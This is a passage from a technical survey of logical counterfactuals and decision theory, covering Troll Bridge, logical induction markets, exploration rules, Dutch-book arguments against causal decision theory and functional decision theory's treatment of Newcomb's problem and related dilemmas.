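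Garrabrant conjectured that a conclusion is a genuine counterfactual consequence of a supposition if it has a short proof from that supposition and its denial has a much longer proof or none. Eisenstat devised the bridge problem to refute this. If the agent searches only proofs up to length n, the proof that crossing would blow up the bridge is short, with a length that grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Any proof that crossing is safe must be longer than n, because the agent would otherwise find it and cross. The shorter proof therefore supports the wrong conclusion. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a revised conjecture based on a measure of distance between statements, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

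A more direct repair would forbid proofs that use the agent's own code, and treat its output as an unknown. In Newcomb's problem, the environment's code is enough to establish both payoffs. At the bridge, the agent would no longer be certain of an explosion, but it couldn't prove that crossing was safe either. Newcomb's problem is easy here because Slepnev's environment calls the agent by name in both places where its choice matters. If the predictor ran a copy written in another programming language, the agent would have to examine its own code to prove that the copy always returns the same answer. The rule would forbid that proof, so the agent couldn't establish the connection between its choice and the contents of the box.

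## Assigning probabilities to mathematics that is not yet settled

An agent that can't prove that a copy of its program will return the same answer may still have good evidence that it will, because the two have agreed on every problem so far. A proof search can't use this evidence, since it treats all unproved statements alike, however many of their instances have come out true. Probabilities would let the agent use it, but standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The agent therefore needs another standard for judging its probabilities before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues propose one called logical induction.

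### A market in mathematical statements

"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices. Every statement has a share worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives a statement a probability of 0.75 must buy or sell that statement's shares at 75 cents that day. A slow deductive process outputs theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have output everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

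The traders are programs that see the history of prices and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning that the time a trader takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also change continuously with the prices. Continuity is needed for statements such as "this statement's price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a trader should buy; otherwise it is false and a trader should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

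We value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the statement is proved, the trader risks another 50 cents each day. After that, every share it holds is worth $1, and it gains another 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. If Peano arithmetic proves "P or Q" but neither P nor Q, a trader can buy ten shares of P at 20 cents and ten of Q at 30 cents for a total of $5, and together the shares must be worth at least $10.

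Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Because traders are continuous, there are always prices at which a given trader makes no trades. The algorithm merges more and more traders into one over time, and each day it searches for prices at which the merged trader makes no trades. It is computable but far too slow to use.

### What the criterion guarantees

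Many properties follow because no trader can exploit the market. The price of each statement converges to a limit, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying whenever the price was low and selling whenever it was high. The prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refuted statements to 0. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% long before it can compute the digit. If a program only outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to give the three possible outputs for the nth input probabilities that add up to about 1, even when the program takes too long to run.

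The limiting probability of a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of a share in the statement fell toward 0, a trader that bought one share each time the price halved would spend at most $1 in total but collect infinitely many shares, each of which might still be worth $1.

These are all guarantees about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. For example, one could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence would still meet the criterion.

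### Conditioning on a statement that may be false

The simplest way to answer a logical counterfactual with these prices is to divide the price of "A and B" by the price of A, which gives the conditional probability of B given A.

Let H be the false statement that 3871 is prime, and F the statement that 11613, which is 3 × 3871, has exactly four divisors. Before anyone has found a factor of 3871, the market might price H at 0.2 and "H and F" at 0.19. The probability of F given H is then 0.95. We want this answer even though F is false. A mathematician in 1993 could have reasoned in the same way about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.

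If we condition a logical inductor on a statement, the resulting prices provably form a logical inductor for the theory with that statement added as an axiom. All the properties above then carry over to reasoning under the supposition, at least as long as the statement is consistent with the axioms.

The problem starts when the deductive process outputs the fact that 3871 is 7 × 553. The probabilities of H and of "H and F" must then both fall to 0, and the criterion hardly constrains their ratio as they fall.

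| Stage | Price of H | Price of "H and F" | Probability of F given H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refutation | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| After it, in one market | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| After it, in another market | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| When both prices reach 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A trader who sells H at 0.0002 makes a fiftieth of a cent per share. If the prices fall fast enough, the total of all such profits is finite, so both markets satisfy the criterion even though their answers about the divisors differ greatly.

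The theorem about conditional prices doesn't help, because it becomes vacuous. A trader's holdings have a value only in assignments that agree with everything published. Once H is an axiom and its denial is a published theorem, no assignment agrees with both. From that day on there are no valuations, so no trader's valuations can rise without limit. Any prices then count as a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, just as any counterfactual with an impossible antecedent counts as true under vacuism.

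A false statement doesn't cause this problem if the axioms can't refute it. For example, Peano arithmetic can't refute "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", because that would mean proving its own consistency. A logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic gives this statement a positive probability for ever, so the inductor can always condition on it. But Peano arithmetic does prove which digit the banknote program returns, so the probability of the other digit goes to 0.

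### Going back to an earlier day

The market gave a sensible answer before the refutation, so the agent could keep its old prices and use those. This works well for 3871.

Using an earlier day's prices works less well for an agent that has learned a lot since. If the banknote program goes back to a day when it was still uncertain of its output, it may not yet have worked out what the banknotes pay. There may be no suitable day if the output is easier to compute than its consequences. The criterion also doesn't guarantee that prices are good on any particular day, so an agent that consults day 23 can't be sure that day's prices are.

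Another proposal is meant to let the agent use later knowledge again. It adapts an idea from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person. In outline, the agent chooses a quantity Y that, according to the early market's prices, carries no information about the supposition. For each possible value of Y, it uses the early market to find the probability of the conclusion given the supposition and that value. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each value of Y by its probability in the later market. What the agent has learned about Y can affect the result, but it can't rule out the supposition.

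The proposal's author later reported that it had major flaws. The banknote program shows how hard it is to find a suitable Y. The program most needs to carry back what each banknote pays. But it takes whichever banknote pays more, so even an early market that understands this will treat the payoffs as strong evidence about the output. The independence condition therefore excludes the payoffs, which the agent needs for its decision.

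### A price that nobody can correct

Scott Garrabrant, the logical induction paper's first author, described two obstacles to making decisions with a logical inductor. The first arises even if the agent's output is still uncertain when it chooses.

On each day n, an agent faces a new copy of the banknote problem. Aₙ is the banknote it takes, 5 or 10, and its payoff is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, which is 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. Let Eₙ stand for an expected value calculated from that day's prices. The agent's rule is:

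Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and otherwise Aₙ = 10.

We hope the agent eventually learns to take the ten, but Garrabrant showed that with at least one logical inductor, it keeps taking the five.

The construction uses conditional contracts. A contract on B given A pays $1 if A and B are both true, pays nothing if A is true and B is false, and refunds the buyer if A is false. If the contract costs q dollars, a trader can build it from ordinary shares by buying one share of "A and B" and q shares of "not A". Now suppose one trader starts with almost all the money in the market.

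1. The trader spends its money on conditional contracts that hold Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) at about 0.5 and Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10) at about 0.
2. The agent compares the two numbers and takes the five.
3. The payoff is 0.5, so the contracts about the five were accurately priced and the trader breaks even on them.
4. The agent did not take the ten, so the contracts about the ten end in refunds.
5. The trader has all its money back and does the same thing the next day.

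(If the outcome takes longer than a day to compute, the trader can do this on a selection of days that are far enough apart.)

Other traders may know that the ten would pay 1, but they don't have enough money to move the price, and their bets are refunded too, so they never get richer. Since no trader makes unlimited profits, the criterion allows a price of 0. The market is in the same position as the proof-searching program that took the five because of a spurious counterfactual.

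One reader of the example pointed out that a small change to the inductor fixes the problem. It is easy to prove here that Uₙ is Aₙ/10, so an inductor that must give probability 1 to everything already proved and must respect "and", "or" and "not" can't value the ten at 0. But the reader agreed that this fix is of limited use, because inductors are meant for payoffs that nobody can prove in time. Another reader suggested adding traders who keep the probability of each action above some minimum. That doesn't help, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the ten, not if the market merely gives that some probability.

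Giving each action its own market leads to a similar difficulty. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen has each trader bet under the assumption of each possible action, which produces a separate set of prices for every action. After the agent acts, the traders gain or lose only on the bets they made for the action it took. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals but offers it as a natural baseline.

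### Exploring at random

The rich trader would lose its money if the agent sometimes took the ten, so one repair is to make the agent try everything occasionally. Let ε be a small number such as 0.01, and let Pₙ be the day's prices. The new agent works down this list until a line applies:

1. If Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, take the five.
2. If Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, take the ten.
3. If Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), take the five.
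4. Otherwise, take the ten.

This is a version of the chicken rule for probabilities. The agent needs no source of randomness, because the first two lines are circular in the same way as the statement about its own price. Suppose the ten looks better. If the market prices "the agent takes the five" below ε, the agent takes the five and buyers of that share profit. If the price is higher, the agent takes the ten and buyers lose. The price therefore stays close to ε, and the agent takes the five on about that fraction of days, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict.

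Contracts about both banknotes now come due occasionally. A trader who prices the ten at 0 loses money each time the agent takes it, and eventually other traders can correct the price. Garrabrant concluded that this agent learns to take the ten on all but a fraction ε of days.

Some actions are too dangerous to try even once, and an agent that explores in this way will eventually press a button that destroys the world if it has one. Garrabrant thought there was a deeper problem, which is that the agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because one of the first two lines made it. What happens in the second case may be a poor guide to what would happen in the first, particularly if anything in the environment responds to how predictable the agent is.

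He showed this by changing the payoff to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets a little more for taking the ten, but it gets far more if the market expects it to take the five. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. With ε at 0.01, the payoffs are:

| What the agent usually does | Payoff on a day it takes the five | Payoff on a day it takes the ten |
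|---|---|---|
| Takes the ten | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Takes the five | 0.104 | 0.109 |

An agent that usually takes the five does about nine times as well as one that usually takes the ten, but an agent can't learn this by exploring. The market can't predict which days are exploration days, so its prediction for a given day is the same whichever banknote the agent takes. In both rows, taking the ten yields 0.005 more. The agent therefore learns that the ten is better, usually takes it, and gets 0.011.

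The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose an exploring agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy it. Both start by cooperating. When the agent betrays the opponent at random, the opponent hasn't foreseen it, so the agent gains. The agent learns to betray more often, and the opponent learns to expect it. The agent's experiments never reveal that its habits are making the opponent less cooperative.

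If an early stage of the inductor chooses the exploration days, predictors can compute those days in advance, and the prediction will vary with the action. But later stages of the agent's own inductor can also compute those days, so on an ordinary day they can rule out exploration. If they can also determine which action looks best, they give every other action a probability close to 0, and conditioning on those actions fails as before.

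A proposed test for theories of counterfactuals reproduces this situation in a simplified form. The agent states what result it expects from each action, and the environment usually takes the action with the best stated result but sometimes explores. The agent gets a prior and an observation that may reveal whether this is an exploration round. The test scores the agent's payoff and the accuracy of its prediction for the action taken. An agent can ignore the observation and condition its prior on each action, which works reasonably well but loses any other information the observation contained. If the agent uses the observation, that may rule out every action but one.

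Several people in the discussion of this test called exploration a hack. Trying a bad-looking option makes sense if the agent will face the same choice many times and can use what it learns. It is much odder to require random mistakes so that a single decision has a well-defined answer. An agent that is still deliberating is already unsure what it will do, and one participant wanted a theory that relied only on that uncertainty.

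### No prior to return to

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns facts that the agent would have done better not to take into account. On each day there is a bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit. A much more powerful predictor doesn't, but it can work out exactly what the agent would do for either value. Let Qₙ be the predictor's probabilities. The payoff is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ · 100 · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000.

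So when the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if it would have taken the five had the bit been 0. If the predictor is always right, two of the agent's possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Take the five if the bit is 0 and the ten if it is 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

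The agent converges on the worse policy. When the bit is 0, it cannot earn a bonus, so it takes the ten. When the bit is 1, what it does today has no effect on what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it takes the ten again.

Garrabrant pointed out that people face similar choices whenever they have something to hide. Refusing to discuss a topic even when you know no secrets about it can be slightly awkward socially, but it means your silence gives nothing away when you do know one. Poker players often make the same tradeoff. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to the second policy, so a decision theory that rejects this policy afterwards is unstable, because the agent would want to replace it in advance.

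An ordinary Bayesian agent can avoid this with updateless decision theory, under which it chooses its policy using its prior, the probabilities it had before it learned the bit. This works because all its later beliefs are the same prior conditioned on different evidence, so the prior already determines what the agent should believe in each case.

A logical inductor's probabilities on day 1,000 are not just its day 1 probabilities conditioned on a list of discoveries, because they also come from longer calculations and from traders that had no influence on day 1. This matters if an agent reasons counterfactually about the result of a computation, such as whether some digit of π is odd. The agent would want to know what it would believe if it had learned everything except that digit. Its beliefs from before it computed the digit can't tell it this, because it was also ignorant of much else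 then.

### A bet against inconsistent expectations

In these examples, the agent assesses an action by its conditional expectation, the payoff the agent expects given that it takes the action. Choosing the action with the highest conditional expectation is called evidential decision theory. An agent could instead use a separate counterfactual expectation, the payoff it would expect if it intervened to take the action. Abram Demski, who co-wrote the *Embedded Agency* survey, calls any theory that uses counterfactual expectations causal decision theory, even when its counterfactuals are logical. He argues that the two expectations must agree, because an agent whose expectations differ will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

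Newcomb's problem shows how the bets work. This time the small box holds $1, the big box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and believes that its choice can't affect what is already in the big box. Its counterfactual expectation for taking both is then $1 + 0.5 × $10 = $6. Its conditional expectation for taking both is $1, because it knows the predictor is always right.

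Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a contract for $2. The contract pays $6 minus the contents of the boxes if the agent takes both, and nothing if it takes one. The agent values the contract using its ordinary probabilities, as it would a bet on the weather. It sees a 50% chance of receiving $6 − $1 = $5, so it values the contract at $2.50 and buys it.

As the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations:

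- If it took both boxes, it would expect to find $6, so the contract would pay 6 − 6 = $0. Selling is better.
- If it took one box, the contract would pay nothing. Selling is better.

The agent sells the contract for $1 whatever it decides to do, and it has lost $1. If it then takes both boxes, it finds $1 in them, and the contract it sold would have paid $5.

In general, let cdt(a) be the counterfactual expectation of action a, and edt(a) its conditional expectation. The contract pays cdt(a) − U if the agent takes a, where U is the payoff, or U − cdt(a) if edt(a) is the larger of the two. In advance it is worth

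P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|,

and the bookmaker can sell it for anything less than this. At the moment of choice it is worth nothing by the agent's own lights, so the agent will take any smaller sum for it.

The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will do, or anything else that the agent doesn't know. But the argument makes several assumptions.

- The agent gives action a a probability above zero until it decides. Otherwise it would not pay anything for the contract.
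- It values a bet in advance by conditional expectation, and values everything that forms part of the decision by counterfactual expectation.
- Buying the contract doesn't change what it expects to do, or what it expects to happen. Demski suggests making the bets very small, so that they matter only if two actions are otherwise tied.
- Its expectations don't change between the two offers.

Critics have focused on the first and last of these. As the agent in the example leans towards taking both boxes, it should come to expect that the big box is empty. Its counterfactual expectation for taking both then falls from $6 towards $1, the contract becomes worth nearly $5 to it, and it won't sell for $1. Demski replies that the agent receives no new information between the offers, because considering an action is not the same as learning that one will take it. That is fair for an agent that is undecided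 until the last moment. An agent that can foresee its own choice escapes the bets, but by then its two expectations for the action it will take have converged anyway.

Another objection is that an agent might give an action a positive probability only because it sometimes explores. Such an agent buys the contract because of the times when it explores, but at those times it can't choose whether to sell, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. Demski accepts this, but answers that a decision theory should give good advice to any agent, and this theory would still have advised selling.

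*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) is a published argument along the same lines. It describes a single choice in which causal decision theory loses money on average, then extends it to a series of choices in which the loss is certain. Demski refers to this work in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of his argument, where he also wonders how much weight such bets should carry. Weatherson (2024) gives a reason for caution in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* He writes that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and he describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory.

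Even if we accept the argument, it is weakest where logical counterfactuals are most needed. The possible loss is proportional to P(a), the probability the agent assigns to taking action a. An agent that thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action can be badly wrong about the action's consequences and lose almost nothing. If the banknote program has already proved that it returns 1, no bookmaker can profit from its beliefs about what would happen if it returned 0.

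The argument also doesn't show how the agent can do well. In the game that rewards being predicted to take the five, the conditional expectations favour the ten, so an agent whose counterfactual expectations match them will take the ten and miss the large reward. Demski describes the view that counterfactual and conditional expectations are equal as almost the most boring possible account of logical counterfactuals, since the interesting problems then lie in how to use them.

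### Agreement without derivation

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, but that the agent shouldn't compute one from the other. If the two have to agree, it seems simplest to drop the counterfactual ones. Demski resists this because of Troll Bridge, where an agent that uses conditional expectations proves that crossing a safe bridge would blow it up.

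Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Then no bookmaker can exploit the agent. We can try to repeat the proof, again letting B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves B.
2. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
3. Its counterfactual expectation doesn't follow from the conditional one, so it can stay at 10.
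4. The agent acts on its counterfactual expectation and crosses.
5. It has crossed for an ordinary reason, and not because arithmetic is inconsistent, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the payoff is 10.

The original proof depended on showing that if Peano arithmetic proves B, then B is true. Here the supposition leads to a safe crossing instead, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and this argument doesn't prove B. Without a proof of B, the conditional expectation stays at 10, the same as the counterfactual one. The two differ only under the supposition in line 1, which never comes true.

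A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent crosses because its two expectations differ. Demski thinks this would make the problem unfair. Such a troll punishes every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectation, and agents that do decide that way don't cross. No agent could cross safely, so staying would be sensible.

Demski compares this view of counterfactuals with probability theory. The axioms of probability require beliefs to be coherent, so the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, he thinks that many different counterfactual beliefs can be reasonable, and that theorists should look for the few constraints these beliefs must satisfy.

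One constraint Demski is confident about is that if A is true, and B would be true if A were true, then B is true. This lets an agent test its counterfactual beliefs about an action by taking it. He expects the agent to try an unpromising action, without being forced to, when the value of the information would outweigh the likely loss, but not when it fears a disaster.

This constraint alone is too weak, since an agent could satisfy it and still lose to the bookmaker. The theory also needs constraints that bring the two expectations together as the agent learns, without making the counterfactual expectations follow every proof. Demski had not found these constraints when he wrote, and he described what he had as a set of open problems.

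### How to settle a bet on what did not happen

The main difficulty is again what to do with bets about actions the agent didn't take. Demski illustrates it with the same two boxes, but now the agent faces them repeatedly. One group of traders thinks the choice doesn't affect the contents, while another thinks the contents match the choice.

| Expected payoff | Contents don't depend on the choice | Contents match the choice |
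|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes one box | 10 × P(one box) | 10 |
| If the agent takes both | 1 + 10 × P(one box) | 1 |

Because the predictor is perfect, the second group is right whichever action the agent takes, and we would like the agent to adopt its view. But suppose the first group has most of the money, and the agent takes one box and finds $10. The price of the payoff from one box moves to 10. The first group now reasons that the $10 was there all along, so taking both boxes would have brought $11, and its bets move the price of the payoff from both to about 11. The second group had bet on 1 and seems to lose its money, although it predicted the outcome correctly. Demski was not certain that this would continue forever, and left that to be checked.

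Refunds would protect the second group, because its bets about taking both boxes would be cancelled. But refunds also allowed the rich trader to keep the banknote agent taking the five. When bets about untaken actions are refunded, traders lose no money for being wrong, but if those bets stay open instead, the traders with the most money decide what they are worth. An agent that used refunds would still need some form of the chicken rule to make sure it occasionally took each action, and Demski expects to keep that rule.

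Ordinary conditional contracts don't solve Troll Bridge either. A contract on "the payoff is 10" given "the agent crosses" contains a share of "the agent crosses and the payoff is 10". If Peano arithmetic proves B, that share is worthless, so the contract's price collapses and the agent doesn't cross. Demski suggested a contract that traders can't split into such shares. It would pay out only once the agent had crossed or failed to cross, not on a proof of B alone. A trader who sold it because of the proof would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. Demski admitted that this sounded like "a huge hack", and he had not shown that a market with such contracts would behave as he wanted.

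One commenter doubted that separating the two kinds of expectation would be enough. If the agent derives its counterfactuals from some system X instead of from Peano arithmetic, we can design a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. If X is strong enough to reason about itself, the same proof works inside X. Demski answered that X should be very weak, since counterfactual beliefs needn't obey much logic. But he agreed that an inductor might come to trust a logical system like Peano arithmetic in its counterfactual reasoning, and would then be open to the same argument. He aimed only to make crossing permissible for a rational agent, not to show that refusing to cross is a mistake. An agent that starts out convinced that crossing brings −10, and so never tries it, also satisfies his constraints.

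A human supervisor could supply some of the missing evidence. Demski points out that the supervisor could comment on the agent's expectations for actions it didn't take, especially expectations that look badly wrong. If the supervisor has no better account of logical counterfactuals than the agent does, they face the same problem, though most people's judgement would be good enough for a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note.

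Readers have since asked whether anyone has worked out the mathematics. One of them outlined a theory that was meant to have the agent cross the bridge, keep the two kinds of expectation consistent with each other, and give answers that a computer could calculate efficiently for small problems. The theory did not explain how an agent would learn its counterfactuals from experience.

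## Intervening on the output of one's own algorithm

An agent could also start from a model of what depends on its output, instead of learning this from bets. The model would be a causal graph like the one for the gas grill, with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. To compare its options, the agent would set that node to each possible output in turn and recompute everything downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) built a decision theory on this idea in *Functional Decision Theory* and named it after the mathematical function that the agent's algorithm computes.

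The graph for the banknote program needs only two nodes, the output and the payoff, with an arrow from the first to the second. Even if the program has already proved that it returns 1, it can set the output to 0 and find a payoff of five dollars, because the intervention deletes whatever fixed the output at 1. The program's owner can do the same calculation after reading the log. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that the agent faces the same question before and after it chooses. The question is what would follow if f(x) were c, where f is the agent's algorithm and x is its situation.

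The graph also gives a sensible answer at Troll Bridge. No arrow leads from the agent's output to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, so when the agent sets its output to "cross", it stays as confident as before that arithmetic is consistent and that the bridge will hold.

These graphs are easy to draw because we already know what depends on the output. The difficult cases are those where something depends on the output even though the agent's action doesn't cause it.

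### Two calculators

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard example. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, one box holds $1,000, and the other, B, holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to take B alone. The amounts are the same as Slepnev's, but this predictor can make mistakes, and only 99% of her past predictions have been right.

Agents that take only box B usually leave with a million dollars. But whatever is in B is already there, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000.

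Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, we can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for this relation between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same mathematical function, whether or not either causes the other. The predictor's model of the agent, whether it is a simulation or notes on paper, computes roughly the function the agent computes. The predictor's errors weaken the connection, as a faulty circuit in a calculator would, but don't remove it.

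Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone does not imply subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one were green.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators would agree even without a shared history, so ordinary causes don't fully explain their agreement. Their example is a pair of calculators, one built by humans and the other by aliens across the universe who discovered arithmetic independently.

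### Which node the agent sets

Under evidential, causal and functional decision theory alike, an agent takes the action a with the highest expected payoff, but each theory calculates the expectation differently. Let V be the payoff, Act the agent's physical action, and Obs what it has observed. Let Alg(x) be the output of its algorithm when the input is x. The agent maximises:

- in evidential decision theory, E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
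- in causal decision theory, E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- in functional decision theory, E(V | do(Alg(x) = a))

An evidential agent treats its action as evidence about everything correlated with it. The causal and functional formulas both use the do operator, which cuts a node off from its usual determinants before setting it, but they apply it to different nodes. A causal agent sets its physical action, so only the effects of that action change. A functional agent sets the output of its algorithm, which is upstream of both its action and any prediction somebody makes by modelling the algorithm. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sets out all three operations on one graph of Newcomb's problem.

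The functional agent's model contains a node for the result of the calculation the agent is using the model to perform. This is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the result, not its value. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

### The calculation at 99% accuracy

Suppose a causal agent gives probability p to box B being full. Setting Act doesn't change p, because no arrow leads from the action to the box. Taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. The second amount is larger by $1,000, whatever p is.

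If a functional agent sets its output to "only B", the predictor has probably foreseen this, so B is full with probability 0.99. If the agent sets its output to "both", B is full with probability 0.01.

Only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

| Decision theory | Value of taking only B | Value of taking both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 | Only B |
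| Causal | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both |
| Functional | $990,000 | $11,000 | Only B |

(Yudkowsky and Soares print the first figure for the evidential agent as $999,000, but it should be $990,000.) The predictor could be much less accurate than this, since a functional agent takes only B as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

By the end of this calculation, the functional agent is 99% sure that B is full. This is no reason to change its mind and take the other $1,000 as well, because its confidence depends on its algorithm not returning "both". To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that its algorithm does return "both", and under that supposition B is probably empty.

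Evidential and functional agents choose differently in the smoking lesion problem. In the problem's imaginary world, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and usually gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes. The lesion doesn't contain a model of the agent's decisions, so the agent's graph has no arrow from its output to the lesion.

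The do operator also avoids the division by zero that stops an evidential agent from evaluating an action it is certain it won't take.

### An opponent who usually makes the same choice

In the prisoner's dilemma, Soares and Fallenstein give the agent these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the opponent cooperates with probability p, a causal agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects, even against an identical copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent is then considering a case where one copy cooperates and the other defects, although identical deterministic programs always do the same thing.

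Causal decision theory can therefore involve impossible suppositions too. *Operationalizing FDT* gives an example in which three identical copies of a deterministic agent are each offered a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press the button and loses $1 if exactly one does. A causal agent knows that the other two copies will act alike. If they both press, pressing as well adds nothing, and if neither does, pressing costs $1. The agent therefore doesn't press, and it misses out on the $1,000 to avoid a penalty that three identical copies could never incur.

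Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure they call graphical updateless decision theory. For each of its policies, the agent sets the node for its algorithm to that policy and recomputes the graph. It then adopts the policy with the highest expected payoff. Against an identical copy, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

They also consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The opponent's node now has one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a random variable. Setting the algorithm's node doesn't change the random variable, so the opponent matches the agent with probability 0.8 whichever output is set.

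Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it would defect if the opponent matched it less than 75% of the time.

### What the agent has already seen

Before comparing its actions, a causal agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed. A functional agent uses the observation only to identify which node to intervene on, Alg(x). This difference matters when the agent has observed something that depends on its own output.

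In a problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert. She is very good at predicting people, and she takes the agent to town only if she expects it to pay her once they arrive. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000 to the agent and paying costs it 1. The agent is now in town and must decide whether to pay.

*Operationalizing FDT* describes two ways to define the intervention. The agent can set its output and keep everything it knows, including the fact that it is in town. Or it can first forget the values of all nodes downstream of its output and then recompute them.

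| What the agent does with its knowledge | Payoff if the output is "pay" | Payoff if the output is "don't pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the fact that it is in town | 999 | 1,000 |
| Forgets it and recomputes | 999 | 0 |

The two definitions agree for ordinary causes, because an action's effects come after it and an agent that is still choosing hasn't seen them. In a graph of logical dependence, the agent can already have seen the effects, and then it pays only if it forgets what it saw.

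In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) calls recommendations of this sort insane. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who doesn't pay, but Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant because you are being blackmailed now. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a rational agent acts as it would have committed itself in advance to act. Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

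Schwarz also gives a case in which supposing a different output affects whether the agent would exist. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he values his own existence highly. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were not to have children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. The theory therefore recommends that he have children. This conclusion depends on whether the father's algorithm had the same input, which a graph would have to specify.

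### The missing graph

Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator, which they call "true", that takes any statement of logic or mathematics and updates the agent's probabilities to represent a world where that statement holds. Their example is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. (The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.) Since Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, such an operator would also have to determine whether that proof would still be valid.

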